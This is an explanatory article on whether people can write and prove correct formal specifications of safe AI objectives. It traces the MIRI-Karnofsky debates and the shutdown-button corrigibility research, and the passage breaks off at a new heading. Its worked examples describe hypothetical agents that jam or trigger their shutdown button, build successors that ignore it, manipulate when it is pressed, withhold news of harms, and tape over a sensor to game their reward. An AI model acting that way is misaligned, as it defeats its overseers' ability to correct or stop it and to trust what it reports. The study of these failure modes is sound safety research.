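# Can humans reliably write correct formal specifications of safe AI objectives?

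## What is a formal specification of a safe objective, and what would make it correct?

A formal specification is a statement in mathematics or logic of what a system must do or aim at, precise enough to use in proofs. Cryptographers write them for encryption schemes, and programmers for operating systems. Since about 2001, some researchers have hoped to formally specify a goal or rule that a very capable AI could safely follow, and then prove that it is safe. How often such attempts succeed depends on what counts as success, so this section defines the terms.

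### Objectives, utilities and proofs

An objective is whatever the makers of an AI system build it to bring about or maximise. They often write it as a utility function. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define utility as a function that assigns a real number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. They use "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. The numbers let an agent weigh conflicting goals. A taxi program whose only goal is to reach the station has no basis for trading speed against safety, whereas a utility function specifies how much of one to give up for the other. When the results of an action are uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds these up, and picks the action with the highest total.

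In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, the objective is usually a reward function, which returns a number after each step the system takes. Training adjusts the system to increase the sum of those numbers. The designers have to compute the number from something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they care about. Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote about a vacuuming agent that "you often get what you ask for". If the owner scores the agent by the weight of dirt it picks up, a clever agent will carry in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again. The owner wanted to score how clean the floor is, but that is harder to measure than the weight of a bag of dirt.

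A theorem is a statement that follows from stated premises, and its proof is the chain of steps from the premises to the statement. Proof appeals to safety researchers because it covers every case the premises allow. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that tests, by contrast, check a program on finitely many inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

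### Friendly AI and the narrower ambition

Friendly AI was the early name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity by design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for a set of outward behaviours that a person would roughly call friendly, rather than a particular internal design. He conceded that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about what those behaviours are. He also ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it would fail in the long run.

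His employer, then the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), became the main advocate of relying on mathematics to make AI safe. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a 2005 mailing-list comment in which Yudkowsky explained the appeal of proofs. If the underlying logic is consistent, he wrote, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. The same essay rejects the phrase "provably Friendly", which MIRI's staff tried to avoid because readers took it for a 100% guarantee.

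Researchers have wanted two different things from a specification. The more ambitious goal is to specify everything an AI should value, completely enough that people could leave it to run unsupervised. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles by Yudkowsky, describes such an AI as one that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and is therefore safe even if it doesn't accept human attempts to stop it. The more modest goal is to specify a single safety property, usually corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), for instance, is a mathematical model of a human, a robot and a switch that the human can press and the robot can disable.

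*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) has a broader goal than specifying shutdown, but a much narrower one than specifying all human values. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system violates a safety specification. A verifier produces the guarantee relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings behave.

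These ambitions set very different standards of correctness. A specification of everything worth valuing is wrong if it leaves out one thing that matters, and it is unclear whose values it should include. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement between people about how AI should behave as a fundamentally unsolvable problem, though one that institutions such as voting can manage. It adds that even one person's preferences are hard to specify, because they shift with context and sometimes contradict each other. A rule about shutdown avoids most of these problems, because its author doesn't have to decide what is worth valuing. But it guarantees less, since an AI that always accepts shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone shuts it down.

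### Five ways for a proved design to fail

Suppose the makers of a household robot tell it to minimise the dirt that its sensor reports, and want a theorem before they sell it. Their requirement is that the sensor reads zero within four hours of switching on. Their premises are these:

- The floor starts with at most 60 grams of dirt, and at most 5 more grams arrive each hour.
- The robot can lift at least 20 grams an hour while any dirt remains.
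- The sensor reads zero whenever the floor is clean.
- The robot takes whichever course of action brings the reading to zero soonest.

We can prove this by working out how long cleaning would take. The dirt would fall by at least 20 − 5 = 15 grams an hour, so the floor would be clean and the sensor would read zero within 60 ÷ 15 = 4 hours. The robot takes the fastest course available, so it needs at most 4 hours.

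Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of such a theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." φ is the list of premises and ψ is the zero reading. They point out that a verified agent can still turn out badly, either because φ is false in the real world or because people dislike the result even though the agent satisfies ψ. It helps to divide these failures more finely and to include mistakes in the proof and in building the system, which gives five kinds of error.

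A *specification error* occurs when the formal statement does not match what its writers meant. Suppose the robot puts tape over its sensor. This takes a few seconds, and the reading drops to zero. Every premise is true, and so is the theorem. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that similarly disables its own vision or covers messes with something it can't see through. *claimcheck* (2026) gives a software example, in which a program is supposed to sort a list but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order.

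The makers might rewrite the requirement to be about dirt on the floor instead of the sensor's reading. But the robot still steers by its sensor, so the proof now needs an extra premise, that the sensor reads zero *only* when the floor is clean. Tape makes that premise false. The specification error has become an *assumption error*, meaning that the proof relies on a false premise about the world, the AI or its users. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows a function of a webcam's input that is satisfied only when the world is safe.

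Assumption errors also have simpler causes. Suppose the family gets a dog and dirt arrives at 25 grams an hour, so the robot falls further behind the longer it works. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this kitchen. Much of cryptography also relies on theorems that apply only if their assumptions hold. Provable security is the practice of proving that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem believed to be hard, but MIRI notes that nobody has proved that such problems are hard.

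An *intent error* occurs when the specification matches what its writers wanted, but what they wanted is harmful. Suppose the owners want a floor with no living germs at any hour, and accept that this takes a lot of bleach. The makers specify exactly that, the robot does it, and the fumes make a toddler ill. Intent errors can be hard to distinguish from specification errors. If the owners had never thought about bleach and would have objected at once, then the formal statement left out part of what they meant, which is a specification error. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers who formalise "perform task X" usually mean X subject to common-sense constraints, which would make many apparent intent errors specification errors.

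A *proof error* means that the conclusion does not follow from the stated premises. For example, the mathematician divides 60 by 20, forgetting that dirt keeps arriving, and concludes that the robot needs three hours. This error could go unnoticed for a long time, because on an ordinary day the floor starts with far less than 60 grams of dirt and the robot finishes early anyway. Published proofs can contain such errors too. MIRI cites a 2007 digital signature scheme whose designers claimed to have proved it secure. Two years later, other cryptographers showed that it was easy to break, and the fault was traced to an undetected error in a four-page proof.

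The remaining kind of error is the *implementation error*, where the system that people build differs from the one they proved safe. For example, a programmer reverses the test for a full dirt container, and the robot empties it onto the carpet. Encryption devices fail in this way when an attacker works out the secret from the power the chip draws, because the proof covered only the algorithm and not the chip's power use. The gap is wider for learned systems. Amodei and colleagues describe designers who specify the correct objective and still get bad behaviour, because the training data was poor or the model was not expressive enough. Song and colleagues say that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have. It may therefore be unclear whether a theorem about an agent that maximises some utility function applies to a trained system.

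If the makers had a flawless proof, the three hours would become four, but the problems with the tape, the dog, the bleach and the reversed test would remain. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core with one of the best-known machine-checked proofs, warn on their project page that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

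A team can, however, reduce implementation errors by extending the theorem to cover more of the finished system. On some processors, the seL4 proofs cover the binary code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. But the extended theorem still rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including working hardware, correct boot code (about 1,200 lines) and, on one type of processor, correct hand-written assembly (about 340 lines). The same page says these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than the proof is.

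### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. Russell and colleagues summarize the two as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Proof errors and implementation errors are failures of verification. Intent errors and specification errors fall under validation, and false assumptions mostly do too, because someone has to check them against the world.

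Verification is the part that machines can do. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It checks each step against the rules of a logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

No such program exists for validation because, as Russell and colleagues explain, proving that satisfying ψ leads to a beneficial agent would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial", and there isn't one. If somebody wrote one, it would be another specification that needed validating. They add that people who verify software commonly find correct specifications harder to write than correct code. A practitioner interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) made the same complaint: after the tool reports success, you still have to know that the specification is good.

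Validation is easier for ordinary software than for AI objectives. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and an automatic prover checked. One component, for a cryptographic scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct for the scheme's smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The prover cleared every obligation, all of which concerned run-time errors, and the component passed the published tests for the smallest set. Only the tests for the larger sets, which compare the program's output with known correct answers, exposed the fault. Validation worked because FrodoKEM has a written standard and known correct answers. A safe objective for a very capable AI has neither, so whoever validates it has to rely on argument, examples and other people's judgement.

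### What "reliably" and "unaided" mean

Strictly, a formal specification is correct when it contains no intent error and no specification error. A theory of a safe objective must meet three more conditions before anyone can act on it: its assumptions must hold, its proof must be sound, and the finished system must match it.

Whether people can do this reliably depends on two quantities. The first is the fraction of specifications put forward as safe by serious researchers that are in fact safe. The second is how well anyone can tell, before use, which ones are. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of every 1,000 attempts are correct, and that reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the faulty ones. They accept 270 correct specifications and 70 faulty ones, so about 79% of what passes review is correct. If only 50 in 1,000 are correct, the same reviewers accept 45 correct ones and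 95 faulty ones, and the figure drops to about 32%. A low success rate is tolerable only with very good review, and review that is good at catching proof errors may do little about the other four kinds of error.

Telling good specifications from bad before use matters more for AI than for most software, which a vendor can usually patch after it fails. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the first major failure of a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. People who expect weaker systems, or slower and more visible failures, can accept a lower standard, because developers could then identify some bad specifications during use.

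*Unaided* means without help from AI systems or machine checking, such as running a proof through Lean. Help from colleagues, referees and rival researchers is allowed, so a mathematician who circulates a draft for a year and fixes the errors readers find is still working unaided.

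## Why did people doubt that researchers could get this right?

Most of the early doubters agreed with MIRI that a very capable AI could be dangerous. They doubted that anyone could write an objective, prove it safe before switching the AI on, and turn out to be right. They argued about this with MIRI's staff from about 2011 to 2014, mostly on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worried about AI.

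### The comparison with cryptography

In a LessWrong comment that Holden Karnofsky quoted in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012, Wei Dai, the programmer behind the widely used encryption library Crypto++, feared that researchers would produce a proof that a design was safe, then find that the proof was wrong or that they had formalised "safety" wrongly. Cryptographers still made both kinds of mistake, he said, after decades of work on how to define and prove security. He expected proofs of friendliness to be even more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and he didn't think researchers would get decades to improve their methods.

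Another commenter objected that proofs about algorithms seem to fail less often than proofs about encryption, and asked why friendliness should be like encryption. Dai guessed at two reasons for the difference in failure rates.

One reason for doubt was that testing catches many faulty algorithms but can't show that an encryption scheme is secure. A faulty sorting program usually fails on some list its author tries, so few people attempt to prove it correct. Running an encryption scheme shows that messages come back intact, but not whether a clever stranger could read them. When testing can't rule out false statements, people try to prove more of them and produce more faulty proofs, even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose people who set out to prove a false statement produce a convincing faulty proof 5% of the time. If testing has left only 20 false statements among 1,000, they will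 produce about one faulty proof. If 400 of the 1,000 are false, they will produce about 20.

Dai's other reason was that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". A definition of security has to cover everything an attacker might do or find out, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, MIRI describes a "provably secure" scheme from 1979 that was vulnerable to an attacker who tricks a user into decrypting a chosen message.

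Dai thought friendliness was worse than security on both counts. He had no failure rates for any of the three, so he could only rank them. His ranking is plausible because nobody can safely test a very powerful AI's goals by switching it on, and a definition of good goals has to cover far more than a definition of a secure message.

Dai came to doubt that researchers could avoid the problem by turning to something easier to specify, such as computer security. He had once held a view similar to that of Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with a similar background, who thought that questions about an AI's goals were hopelessly vague and that people should ask only about security. If certain mathematical functions really are hard to reverse, then no machine can break a cipher built on them, whatever its goals. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) explains why Dai gave up his earlier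 view. He saw little progress against attackers outside cryptography. Even dedicated security programs such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had contained design and coding flaws that made the computers running them vulnerable.

Dai also thought that a full definition of security would still depend on goals. An AI might talk someone out of her goals with a convincing but wrong argument, or subtly turn her robot servant to its own purposes. Whether her property is still secure then depends on what she and the servant are supposed to want, so he concluded that solving security in general is not very different from solving friendliness. Szabo, unpersuaded, replied that goals are worth studying only in actual algorithms or well-defined classes of them. He suggested working on postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a program finishes.

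### Karnofsky's 90%

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He explained in his post why he wouldn't recommend it. His first objection took the form of a thought experiment:

- The institute has built an AI vastly more intelligent than any human.
- It has a formal argument that the AI's utility function is friendly, and believes the argument to be airtight.
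- It has asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument, and they have done so.
- It now switches the AI on and lets it reshape the world.

Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be essentially as bad as if the AI had been unfriendly from the start.

Karnofsky quoted Dai's comment as a good illustration of his own thinking, but thought it understated the risk. He was unsure whether Dai meant only specification errors or also intent errors, in which the programmers' own values turn out to be catastrophic in a way nobody anticipated. He worried about both, and added a kind of assumption error, in which the utility function is fine but the AI's model of the world is flawed, for instance in how it matches observations to predictions. Such a flaw might not show until the AI had changed its surroundings a great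 deal. Like the institute, he believed a small error of any of these kinds could be fatal.

The reason he called overriding was more general: complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops. An engineer who builds a bridge can learn from earlier bridges and from tests on the materials. The people in the thought experiment would be relying on a very complicated theory without having run any experiment on it. (Karnofsky preferred "tool" AI, which would display plans for people to consider instead of carrying them out.)

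The 90% is Karnofsky's judgement. He had no sample of friendly AI theories to count, and he wrote, "I do not have a tight argument for why I believe this". The figure depends heavily on quantities nobody has measured, such as how likely each expert is to spot a flaw. If 99 in every 100 such arguments contain a fatal flaw before review, and each of the 100 experts has an independent 5% chance of spotting it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An argument that passes this review then has about a 37% chance of being flawed. If each expert's chance of spotting the flaw is 1% instead, all 100 miss it about 37% of the time, and an argument that passes has about a 97% chance of being flawed.

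So a figure above 90% is reasonable if the flaws are very hard to see, or if the experts all share blind spots. Karnofsky's example of the flawed world model fits this description, since the flaw may not show up until the AI is acting. For mistakes that a careful reader could catch, 100 careful readers ought to help a lot, and 90% looks too high.

### What the proof was meant to do

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) suspected that Karnofsky was attacking a caricature in which researchers prove something, check the proof carefully and assume the AI is safe. Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own code many times, and he wanted to prove that its goals would stay the same. He didn't think this would guarantee safety, which he said depends mostly on "proving the right thing". If a team did trust in proof alone, he thought a 90% chance of disaster was too low an estimate,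 because most goals that look plausible at first glance and can be proved stable would still kill everyone.

Yudkowsky asked where Karnofsky's figure came from if it did allow for a serious effort to choose the right theorem. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. The brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and the number of subtle mistakes people could make is limited. He asked how anyone could know in advance that 100 brilliant people would miss one.

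The reply's challenge to the number is fair, but a "finite" number of choices can still be too many to get right reliably. If a specification involved 1,000 separate choices, all of which mattered, and researchers got each one right 99% of the time, they would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts. A commenter under the reply made a similar point about a real program, noting that hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining together 14 bugs.

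Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. Dai and Karnofsky could have agreed with this, since Dai objected that researchers wouldn't get enough time and Karnofsky that they wouldn't get the feedback they needed. The two sides disagreed more about what to do than about how hard the problem was.

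Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, set out the institute's position in an October 2013 essay on mathematical proofs. He conceded Dai's points that the formal requirement and the proof could each be wrong. He thought friendliness was much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". He still thought proof was worth having because it gives more confidence than people could get without it. He said that an AI might work if researchers prove it correct, and definitely won't if they don't. He didn't expect anyone to verify the whole system, but suggested that it might be enough to verify a top layer that controls the rest.

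The claim that an unproved AI definitely won't work is much stronger than the claim that proof helps. Yudkowsky gave the main argument for the stronger claim in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a January 2013 post by Fox and Sotala. If every rewrite carries an independent probability p of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. Yudkowsky used the example of a billion rewrites. If p is one in a million, the chance of survival is practically zero. If p is one in a billion, it is about 37%, and a 99% chance requires p to be about one in 100 billion. No realistic amount of testing could show that the risk is that low.

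A proof about rewriting avoids this problem because it covers all billion rewrites at once. The proof itself may be wrong, but that risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites. Yudkowsky thought such a proof was feasible because a computer chip is highly deterministic, so a program could in principle rewrite itself with no random chance of error.

If an AI rewrites itself a billion times and the risks of each rewrite are independent, its makers need something like a proof that its goals stay fixed. But such a proof would be equally valid for bad goals, so it doesn't address Karnofsky's worry about the AI's values.

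### Fallbacks and testing

Fox and Sotala objected on practical grounds that the friendliness proof might be wrong, and that even a correct theory would need compromises and approximations to become a working program, so the finished AI would not be provably friendly anyway. They wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures for the messy systems that other people were likely to build first. They said they would prefer a 40% chance of achieving a method that offers 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. That works out to an expected safety of 16% (0.4 × 0.4) against 10%.

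Yudkowsky didn't accept people's estimates of whether their own ideas would work. He had seen many people propose ideas that they thought had a 40% chance of working and that he was sure had no chance. He believed that only someone aiming for a higher standard would think hard enough to discover that a first design was hopeless. He gave no tally of these ideas, so readers had to rely on his word.

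A commenter who worked as a cryptography research assistant agreed with Yudkowsky that no professional cryptographer promises perfect security. But he also described a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that was found to be false only after a student tried to implement it for a thesis. Someone else asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong.

One suggestion was to use many layers of defence, so that an error in one layer would not make the whole defence fail. For example, the developers could confine the AI and set triggers that go off if it does something its theory rules out. Yudkowsky accepted that such measures could reveal a bad approach in time for the developers to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to fix whatever set off the alarm and then carry on. He also pointed out that a trigger is useless if the AI removes it while rewriting itself, and nobody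 knew how to write a utility function that would lead the AI to keep it.

Another commenter argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find one weakness that defeats every layer at once. The person who proposed the layers replied that this assumes all the layers fail together. Extra checks help a lot if they fail for different reasons but very little otherwise, which is also why it matters whether Karnofsky's 100 experts share a blind spot.

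In October 2013, Yudkowsky clarified which parts of an AI he wanted proofs for. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of his meeting with Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky was happy for a friendly AI to include a vision system that had learned from data by well-understood statistical methods, but he wanted rigour in the parts that directly choose actions or change the AI's own code, where a single error could permanently alter its purpose.

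Steinhardt asked why statistical testing couldn't provide the assurance instead. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistics when the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. But an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer in the situation its makers tested it in, and he didn't believe testing could get them even to 90% confidence.

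Muehlhauser compared the job to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test others and build in spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison made the method look better than it was, because Mars rovers work in an extremely restricted environment. "Space is really nice," he said, "because there's not that much stuff." They agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work than a rover, and Steinhardt added that some of that work should be something other than formal theorem-proving.

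### One error in 10^64 operations

In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai tried to quantify how reliable an AI would have to be and how reliable human reasoning is. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can.) Designers of radioactive equipment try to keep its emissions well below natural background radiation. Kornai applied the same principle to extinction and proposed that AI should pose no greater risk than nature already does.

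There have been five great mass extinctions in the past half billion years, so he took the average gap between them to be 10^8 years. He then assumed that no processor can perform more than 10^56 logic operations a year, based on the Planck time, the shortest meaningful interval in current physics. Multiplying the two gives 10^8 × 10^56 = 10^64 operations between natural mass extinctions. An AI able to cause a mass extinction would therefore have to go wrong no more than once in 10^64 operations, and less often if its makers want a safety margin.

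The estimate is extremely cautious because it assumes that every failure is a catastrophe and that the AI runs at the limit of physics. At the 10^17 operations a year that Kornai gives for the computers of his time, the same reasoning yields a tolerance of one error in 10^25. The figure of 10^56 operations a year also looks too high. One operation per Planck time (about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds) comes to roughly 6 × 10^50 a year, which would relax the tolerance to about one error in 10^59. These differences don't matter in practice, because no engineer could demonstrate any of these rates by testing.

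To estimate how reliable human reasoning is, Kornai listed three errors that went unnoticed for years: a false proof of the four colour theorem from 1879, a mistaken physics calculation from 1939, and an error in a calculation of the electron's magnetism that other physicists relied on until 2007. He assumed that scientists have published at most three million papers in mathematics and physics, which gives an error rate of at least one in a million. This lower bound is very loose, because there are certainly more than three wrong papers. Also, two of the three examples are physics calculations, not proofs.

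The tolerance is a rate per logic operation and the bound is a rate per paper, so subtracting their exponents does not show that human reasoning falls short by 58 orders of magnitude. Converting between them requires knowing how many of the AI's operations depend on a given paper, and how many of those would go wrong if the paper were wrong. A mistake in a safety proof is made once, however long the AI runs, and it might affect all of the operations or, if the result happens to be true anyway, none of them.

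Kornai's more useful conclusion is that people should rely on short proofs. He compared two results about groups, the algebraic structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. The classification of finite simple groups took about 100 people and 20,000 pages, and only a couple of hundred people can judge whether it is right. He imagined a bet in which believers in the proof each win $100 if it has no errors, but die, along with any friends they bring, if it has one. He didn't expect many people to take it. Two people needed only two weeks and 350 lines to verify the first Sylow theorem in a proof assistant, and he thought nearly everyone who knows its proof would take the same bet on it. His own plan, however, was to have a machine verify a 380-page philosophical argument that any rational agent must respect the rights of others.

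### How doubt about an argument limits its conclusion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already worked out a better way to combine these quantities. They were interested in reports which conclude that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety assessments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance given that its argument is sound. Let X be the event that the catastrophe occurs and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

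P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A, and it is the only term the report supplies. In the example, the report's figure for it is 10^-9, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The first product is about 10^-9 and the second is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6, so the total is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

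Skeptics thought that an error rate of one in 1,000 was, if anything, optimistic. A study of biomedical journals estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedicine may well be more error-prone than mathematics, so these figures don't apply directly to mathematics.

A safety theorem whose conclusion is that catastrophe is impossible is an extreme case of the formula, because P(X|A) is zero and all of the remaining risk comes from the second product. For an AI, A holds only if the design is free of intent, specification, assumption, proof and implementation errors. The table below uses invented inputs and is based on the assumptions that these five conditions are independent and equally likely to hold, and that catastrophe follows half the time if any of them fails.

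| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that all five hold | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.25% |

If the proof became certain but the other four conditions stayed at 95%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from about 11% to about 9%.

The formula also makes Karnofsky's estimate easier to argue about. For the total to be above 90% when P(X|A) is close to zero, both P(not A) and P(X|not A) have to be above 90%. He must therefore believe that the argument is almost certainly flawed even after 100 experts have checked it, and that a flawed argument almost certainly leads to disaster. Someone who gives the argument a 95% chance of being flawed, but thinks only half of such flaws are disastrous, gets 47.5%. Yudkowsky mostly disputed Karnofsky's first belief, since he too thought small errors could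 be fatal.

Kornai's bound is also relevant here, because P(not A), the chance that an argument is wrong, is a probability per argument. If a safety argument is no more reliable than the average paper, it has at least a one in a million chance of being wrong. If half of such errors are disastrous, readers are left with a risk of at least one in two million, even if the argument concludes that the risk is one in 10^64.

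Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can generally lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But when the original estimate is near zero, almost any other estimate is higher, so doubt raises the total. They add that although every argument might be flawed, a second, independent argument helps because both would have to be flawed. If each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that both are is one in 100.

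Safety researchers can't get this benefit by proving the same theorem twice. Two teams working from the same specification might well catch each other's proof errors, but if the specification leaves something out, both proofs will too.

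## What happened when researchers tried to specify an AI that accepts being shut down?

The arguments of 2011 to 2014 were about theories that nobody had written down yet. Accepting shutdown looked like a small enough goal to specify in full, and several researchers have since tried. An ordinary utility maximiser won't accept shutdown by default, because staying on usually helps it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. This gives it a reason to keep people away from the off switch.

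Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed what a solution would have to do. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the blog post that released their report, called corrigibility a new problem area in Friendly AI research. They imagined an AI with a shutdown button and wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
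- It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The researchers studied these requirements in a very simple setting. The agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers press the shutdown button, and then takes another. The programmers need to combine a utility function N for normal work, which they don't fully trust, with a utility function S that rewards shutting down.

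### Paying the agent not to care

The obvious way to combine N and S is to use N if nobody presses the shutdown button and S if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, the programmers will press the button half the time, and jamming the button subtracts 1. If shutdown is worth 2, the agent can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 from leaving the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 from jamming it, so it jams the button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent can expect 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from making sure it is shut down, so it tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that it might do something harmful on purpose to make the programmers press the button.

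Neither trick pays if shutdown is worth exactly 10. But a fixed number stops working as soon as the agent's prospects change, for instance because it wins a lottery. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a correction that changes with the agent's prospects, called utility indifference. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action a, the agent receives S + f(a), where

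f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E[N | no press, a] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. Adding this term compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses by shutting down. Subtracting E[S | press, a] cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total, E[N | no press, a], whether or not anyone presses the button.

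This meets the first requirement. By the time the agent chooses its final action, f(a) is fixed, so the agent does what S rewards and shuts down. It also won't give up any normal utility to change the chance that the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues then showed that the same equation can lead an agent to build a successor that ignores the button. Suppose a successor that obeys the button is worth 9.99 in normal use, and one that ignores it is worth 10 because it takes slightly less effort to build. If someone presses the button, S gives 0 for the obedient successor and −1,000 for the disobedient one. The correction adds 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 for the obedient successor and 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 for the disobedient one, which brings their totals to 9.99 and 10. The agent therefore builds the disobedient successor. It would do the same if the penalty were a million, because the correction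 always cancels the penalty in full.

The agent may also "manage the news" by arranging for the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove that arm.

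Soares and colleagues found that their best candidate did not meet the requirement about successors at all, and that cases like the coin broke the requirements about preventing and causing a button press. They also doubted that anyone could define S properly, because an AI halfway through constructing a building may endanger people if it stops everything at once. No one has shown their theorems to be wrong. The error was in the specification, because the utility function did not express what they meant by accepting shutdown. They reported this error in the same paper as the proofs.

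They say Armstrong's own version avoids the successor problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong claimed a full solution to the related problem of agents that manipulate how they acquire values, but only for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. He acknowledged that this restriction might be too strict. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his later result that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it behave as if the event will never happen. This fits the coin example, in which the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

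### Imagining the button both ways

In 2016, Jessica Taylor discussed a variant called causal indifference. The agent imagines that someone sets the button by hand, regardless of what the agent has done. It adds the normal utility it would get if the button were forced to stay unpressed to the shutdown utility it would get if the button were forced down. The table applies both methods to the examples above, assuming that S is 0 whenever everything shuts down properly.

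| Action | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Build a successor that obeys | 9.99 | 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 |
| Build a successor that ignores the button | 10 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The agent now builds the obedient successor and gains nothing from the arm. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed. If its plan would poison a river, it has no reason to lie about this to avoid a button press, but it has no reason to mention it either. None of the five requirements covers this case, because they are about the button, which is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. Taylor had already described shortcomings of the method in "Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference", the post that Carey and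 Everitt cite for it.

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, was more optimistic about indifference. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he stated six requirements, five of them from the 2015 list, and proved that an agent he designed meets all six under certain conditions, which exclude hostile environments with forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features. Carey and Everitt cite his paper among the indifference methods but still conclude that no algorithm satisfies all of the original criteria. Both claims can be true because Holtman's proof applies to his formal versions of the requirements, while Carey and Everitt were judging against the informal definition.

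### Making the robot unsure what people want

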